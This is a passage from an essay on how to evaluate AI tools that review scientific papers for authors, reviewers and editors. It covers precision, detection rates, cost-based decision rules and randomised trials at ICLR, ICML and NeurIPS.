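When an author runs a tool on a draft, the errors it misses do the most harm, especially if a clean report persuades the author to skip another check. A wrong objection usually does less harm because the author knows the study. For example, if the tool wrongly lists the number of pupils as missing from the walking study, the author knows which sentence gives that number.

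The detection rate for each type of error matters most. An author whose paper depends on long proofs should choose a tool by its detection rate for mathematical errors, even if another tool has a better overall rate. The number of wrong objections per report also matters, because the author has to spend time ruling them out. If there are three and each takes 15 minutes, the author loses 45 minutes, which is well worth it to find a serious error before submission. Wrong objections may do more harm to an inexperienced author, who might "correct" a step that was right.

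Authors who run the tool on their own drafts can ignore its score, so it matters little how closely that score matches human scores. Consistency also matters little, because an author who gets different objections from two runs can check both lists. An author could reword a draft until the tool stops objecting, but this does little harm while the report stays private, because it misleads only the author. If a conference also judged papers with the same tool, authors would have a reason to satisfy it instead of finding their errors.

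### A reviewer who wants a second reading

A human reviewer has already read the paper, so a tool helps only if it finds something they missed. Suppose the reviewer catches 30% of serious errors and the tool catches 40%. Together they catch 40% if the tool finds everything the reviewer does, and 70% if they find entirely different errors. Testers should measure how many errors the tool catches that reviewers miss, since the tool's detection rate alone doesn't show this.

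When a reviewer uses the tool to help write a report, the most harmful mistake is a wrong criticism that the reviewer copies into it. The authors then have to answer the criticism, and the editor takes it for an expert's opinion. Reviewers know the paper less well than its authors do, so they are less likely to notice that a criticism is wrong. The most important measure for this use is therefore precision, the share of the tool's individual criticisms that are correct. It also helps if each criticism points to a passage that the reviewer can check.

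Reviewers can ignore how often the tool agrees with human reviewers, because a tool that repeats their points adds nothing. They don't need its overall score either, and seeing it early could sway their own judgement.

### An editor choosing papers for closer checks

An editor might use a tool to decide which submissions to send to a statistician or another specialist. Suppose that a check costs *c*, and that finding a serious flaw avoids a loss of *B*, which includes the cost of a later correction and the time of researchers who would have built on the result. If a flagged paper has a chance *p* of being seriously flawed, the check avoids an average loss of *pB*. The editor should order it if

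*pB* > *c*

Suppose that checking a flagged paper costs $400 and avoids a $2,000 loss if the flag is correct. The check is worth ordering when *p*, the tool's precision for flagged papers, is above 20%.

The tool in the earlier base-rate example catches 70% of seriously flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. At a journal where 10% of submissions are seriously flawed, the tool's precision is 44%, so checking a flagged paper avoids an average loss of $875 and is worth its $400 cost. At a journal where only 2% are seriously flawed, precision is 12.5%, and the same check avoids an average loss of only $250, so the editor shouldn't order it.

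| Seriously flawed papers | Best policy without the tool | Precision of flags | Best policy with the tool | Gain from the tool, per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Check every paper | 75% | Check flagged papers | $108 |
| 10% | Check none | 44% | Check flagged papers | $76 |
| 2% | Check none | 12.5% | Check none | $0 |

When 30% of papers are flawed, checking all of them is worthwhile even without the tool, and the tool saves money by showing which checks to skip. When 2% are flawed, the tool has no value for this decision because its flags are too unreliable to change what the editor does.

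Few editors could estimate *B* in dollars, but they can compare it with the cost of a check. At a precision of 44%, a check is worthwhile if the loss is more than about 2.3 times the cost of the check, and at 12.5%, if it is more than eight times that cost. For a drug trial that doctors will act on, the loss could be hundreds of times the cost, so even flags that are usually wrong are worth checking.

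The rule assumes that the specialist will find the flaw. If they find it with probability *q*, the condition becomes *pqB* > *c*. Reviewers in the BMJ trial reported about 30% of the major errors. At that rate, a check at the journal with 10% flawed papers would avoid only about $260 in expected losses, which is less than the check costs. A specialist who knows what the suspected flaw is will probably do better, so each flag should come with a specific criticism.

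For this use, the most important measure is the precision of flags on the journal's own submissions. An editor can estimate it by checking some flagged papers, but a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If 10 of the first 40 flagged papers are seriously flawed, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% interval from roughly 14% to 40%, so the true figure could still be below the 20% threshold. Checking a random sample of unflagged papers would show how much the tool misses. Missed flaws do less harm if unflagged papers still get an ordinary review, and more if referees read less carefully because the tool found nothing. The editor can ignore how helpful authors find the tool's reports and how well its scores predict acceptance.

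### Stating what a signal is for

Hullman asks developers to name the decision a signal should inform and the hidden quality it is supposed to indicate, and to state what the signal misses and how people may misread or game it. The quality should be narrower than "scientific quality", because a signal may be informative about one part of quality and useless for another. The table applies Hullman's headings to a tool that would flag the walking study.

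| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Signal | Participants chose their own groups |
| Hidden quality | Whether the study can support a claim about cause |
| Decision | Whether to send the paper to a methods specialist |
| Linking assumption | People who choose different groups often differ in ways that affect the result |
| Failures | The authors claim only an association, or the tool misreads the design |
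| Likely misreading | The editor thinks that the flag makes the claim false |
| Likely adaptation | Authors stop reporting how participants joined their groups |

Hullman also asks for training in which reviewers see cases where the signal casts doubt on good research and cases where it misses bad research.

A more demanding version of the proposal requires a number, the *value* of the signal:

value = expected result of the best decision with the signal − expected result of the best decision without it

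The gain per submission in the editor's example is one such value. It is an upper limit because a real editor will not always make the best use of a flag.

A signal has value only if it would sometimes change the decision. This explains Hullman's finding, from a model fitted to 100 psychology replications, that a replication helps to judge an effect's strength but not its direction. In the model, a reviewer passes or flags a result, and scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. In one version, the reviewer should pass results whose true effect is at least 2.8 times the noise, the ratio at which a study has an 80% chance of a significant result. In the other, the reviewer should pass results that have the right direction.

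| What the reviewer has to judge | Right decisions without a replication | Right decisions with one | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the effect is strong enough | 79.4% | 86.2% | 0.068 |
| Whether the direction is right | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0 |

Only about 21% of results are strong enough, so a reviewer without a replication does best to flag every result. A successful replication makes a result worth passing, which improves the reviewer's decisions. When judging direction, the reviewer does best to pass every result, because 78% have the right direction. A failed replication makes a wrong direction more likely, but the right one is still at least as likely, so the reviewer passes the result anyway.

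Knowing whether the original result was statistically significant is also worth nothing for direction, but it is worth 0.049 for strength. Together, the two signals are worth 0.131 for strength, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

The replication's value of zero for judging direction depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that passing a result with the wrong direction is five times as bad as flagging one needlessly. The reviewer should then flag any result with more than a one-in-six chance of a wrong direction. Without a replication, that chance is about 22%, so the reviewer flags everything. In Hullman's model, a successful replication lowers the chance to well below one in six, so the reviewer can pass the result. The replication therefore now has value for judging direction.

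### An automatic accept-or-reject decision

A flag can justify a check without justifying a rejection. If accepting a seriously flawed paper costs *B* and rejecting a sound one costs *L*, software should reject a flagged paper only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*

If the two losses are equal, *p* must be above 50%. The journal where the tool's precision is 44% should therefore check flagged papers but not reject them automatically, because more than half of the rejected papers would be sound.

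Which error does more harm depends on the venue. Medical journal editors may worry most about publishing a flawed trial, while organizers of a conference whose decisions affect careers may worry most about rejecting sound work. Rejected authors can submit elsewhere, but another venue that uses the same model may repeat the mistake.

Nearly every measure matters when no person reviews the decision. Organisers need the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for whole papers. They also need to know whether verdicts change between runs or when the provider replaces the model, and how far authors can raise a score by rewriting the paper. A tool's agreement with past decisions can't replace these tests. Organisers can ignore how polished or helpful the reviews seem, since a tool can write a persuasive report and still make the wrong decision.

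A fair test would also include papers that authors have already revised to get a better review from the tool. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that tests without such papers can overstate the tool's reliability.

Even if a tool does well on all these measures, no measurement can determine who is accountable when an AI-assisted review fails. Baumann and colleagues want research communities to decide this, and Turner argues that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor.

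### Does using a tool improve reviews or papers?

No score of a tool's output can show whether people will use that output well, because reviewers may ignore the tool's correct criticisms or adopt its wrong ones. To measure the tool's effect, organisers can randomly assign who gets it and compare the results.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial of AI feedback to reviewers, which took place at ICLR 2025. The tool read human reviews and suggested how to improve comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper, but it did not review papers itself. The organisers randomly selected 22,467 reviews and left 22,364 as controls. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, five copies of a language model with different roles produced the feedback. Automatic tests then blocked feedback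 that was badly formatted or only repeated the review. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The gap of about 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the tool's effect than the 26.6% figure, because some reviewers would have revised anyway. Being selected for feedback also made reviews 14 words longer on average, authors' replies 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies 5.5% longer.

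These results show that reviewers responded to the feedback, but there is less evidence that the reviews improved. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that this figure covers only a selected group of reviews, whose writers had adopted much of the advice. Overall, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions. The tool also rarely pointed out misunderstandings of a paper, because its developers had told it to do so only when certain. The trial therefore mostly tests whether the tool makes comments more specific, and provides little evidence on whether it makes them more correct.

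The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others. This difference is not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from a very slight fall to a rise of about three percentage points. Even a clear rise wouldn't show that the decisions were better, and Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the papers improved.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 in which organisers randomised the rules on reviewers' use of language models. It compared reviewers who could not use models at all with reviewers who could use them to understand papers and polish their own text. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale. Reviews from the group that could use models were 199 characters longer, but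 area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

Many people broke the rules, so this result doesn't show that language models have no effect on reviewers. Pangram's detector classed 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written under the looser rules. The ban therefore seems to have changed how reviews were written in only about 13% of cases. If it affected scores only in those cases, a change of about half a point in each would still fall within the trial's margin of error. The trial also didn't test AI criticism directly, because even the looser rules barred reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths or weaknesses.

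NeurIPS designed an experiment for 2026 that comes closer to testing a tool. For each paper, it randomly assigns a reviewer to one of three conditions: no assistance, a language model with minimal guidance, or one with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Comparing the last two conditions should show whether guidance matters as well as access. Only consenting reviewers and papers take part. Reviewers in the unassisted condition might also use an outside model, as 22.5% of surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban admitted doing. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

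Area chairs' ratings are also an imperfect measure. In a second comparison at ICML, which randomised papers instead of reviewers, area chairs rated reviews slightly higher when reviewers could use models. Kim and colleagues found that adjusting for length halved the difference, from 0.08 to 0.04 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They also cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which evaluators rated reviews higher after researchers had lengthened them without adding useful information. If area chairs rate the assisted reviews higher at NeurIPS in 2026, someone will still have to check whether the criticisms in those reviews are right.

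Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested whether AI feedback leads authors to revise their preprints, but did not measure whether the revised papers contained fewer errors. They emailed authors feedback on about half of 31,020 preprints and sent nothing for the rest. Within a month, the feedback had raised the number of revised versions by 12.55%. Few authors revise that soon, so this amounts to about one extra revision per 200 papers. Many authors may never have opened the email, and some who revised may have responded to the reminder instead of the advice. The effect was clear only among early-career authors, who may also find it hardest to recognise a wrong objection.

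A trial could measure that by having experts search the final papers for serious errors without knowing which authors or reviewers had used the tool. If 10% of papers normally end up with a serious error and the tool reduces this to 7%, the trial would need about 1,350 papers in each group, by the formula used earlier for comparing detection rates. A large conference receives enough papers for this, but having experts check all 2,700 at $400 each would cost about $1.1 million.

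### Which measures to use together

Each measure has a weakness that another measure can help to expose, so testers should report them in pairs.

| Measure | What it shows | Main failure | Partner measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | How many known errors the tool finds | Real errors may be harder to find or of other kinds | Wrong objections per paper |
| Precision of criticisms | How often an objection is right | Rises if the tool says little or adds trivial remarks | Detection rate for serious errors |
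| Precision of flagged papers | How often a closer check will find a serious flaw | Changes with the base rate | Flaws found in a random sample of unflagged papers |
| Consistency | Whether the same paper gets the same verdict | A tool can repeat the same mistake | Detection rate |
| Agreement with human reviewers | Whether the tool shares their judgement | Rewards shared blind spots | Expert ratings of criticisms that no human made |
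| Brier score on replications | How well the tool forecasts new results | A flawed study can replicate | Detection rate for flaws in study design |
| Score change after cosmetic rewriting | How easily authors can raise a score | Covers only the rewrites tried | Score change between runs on the unedited paper |
| Randomised trial of use | Whether the tool changes what people do | A longer or revised text may be no more correct | Expert count of errors in the final papers |
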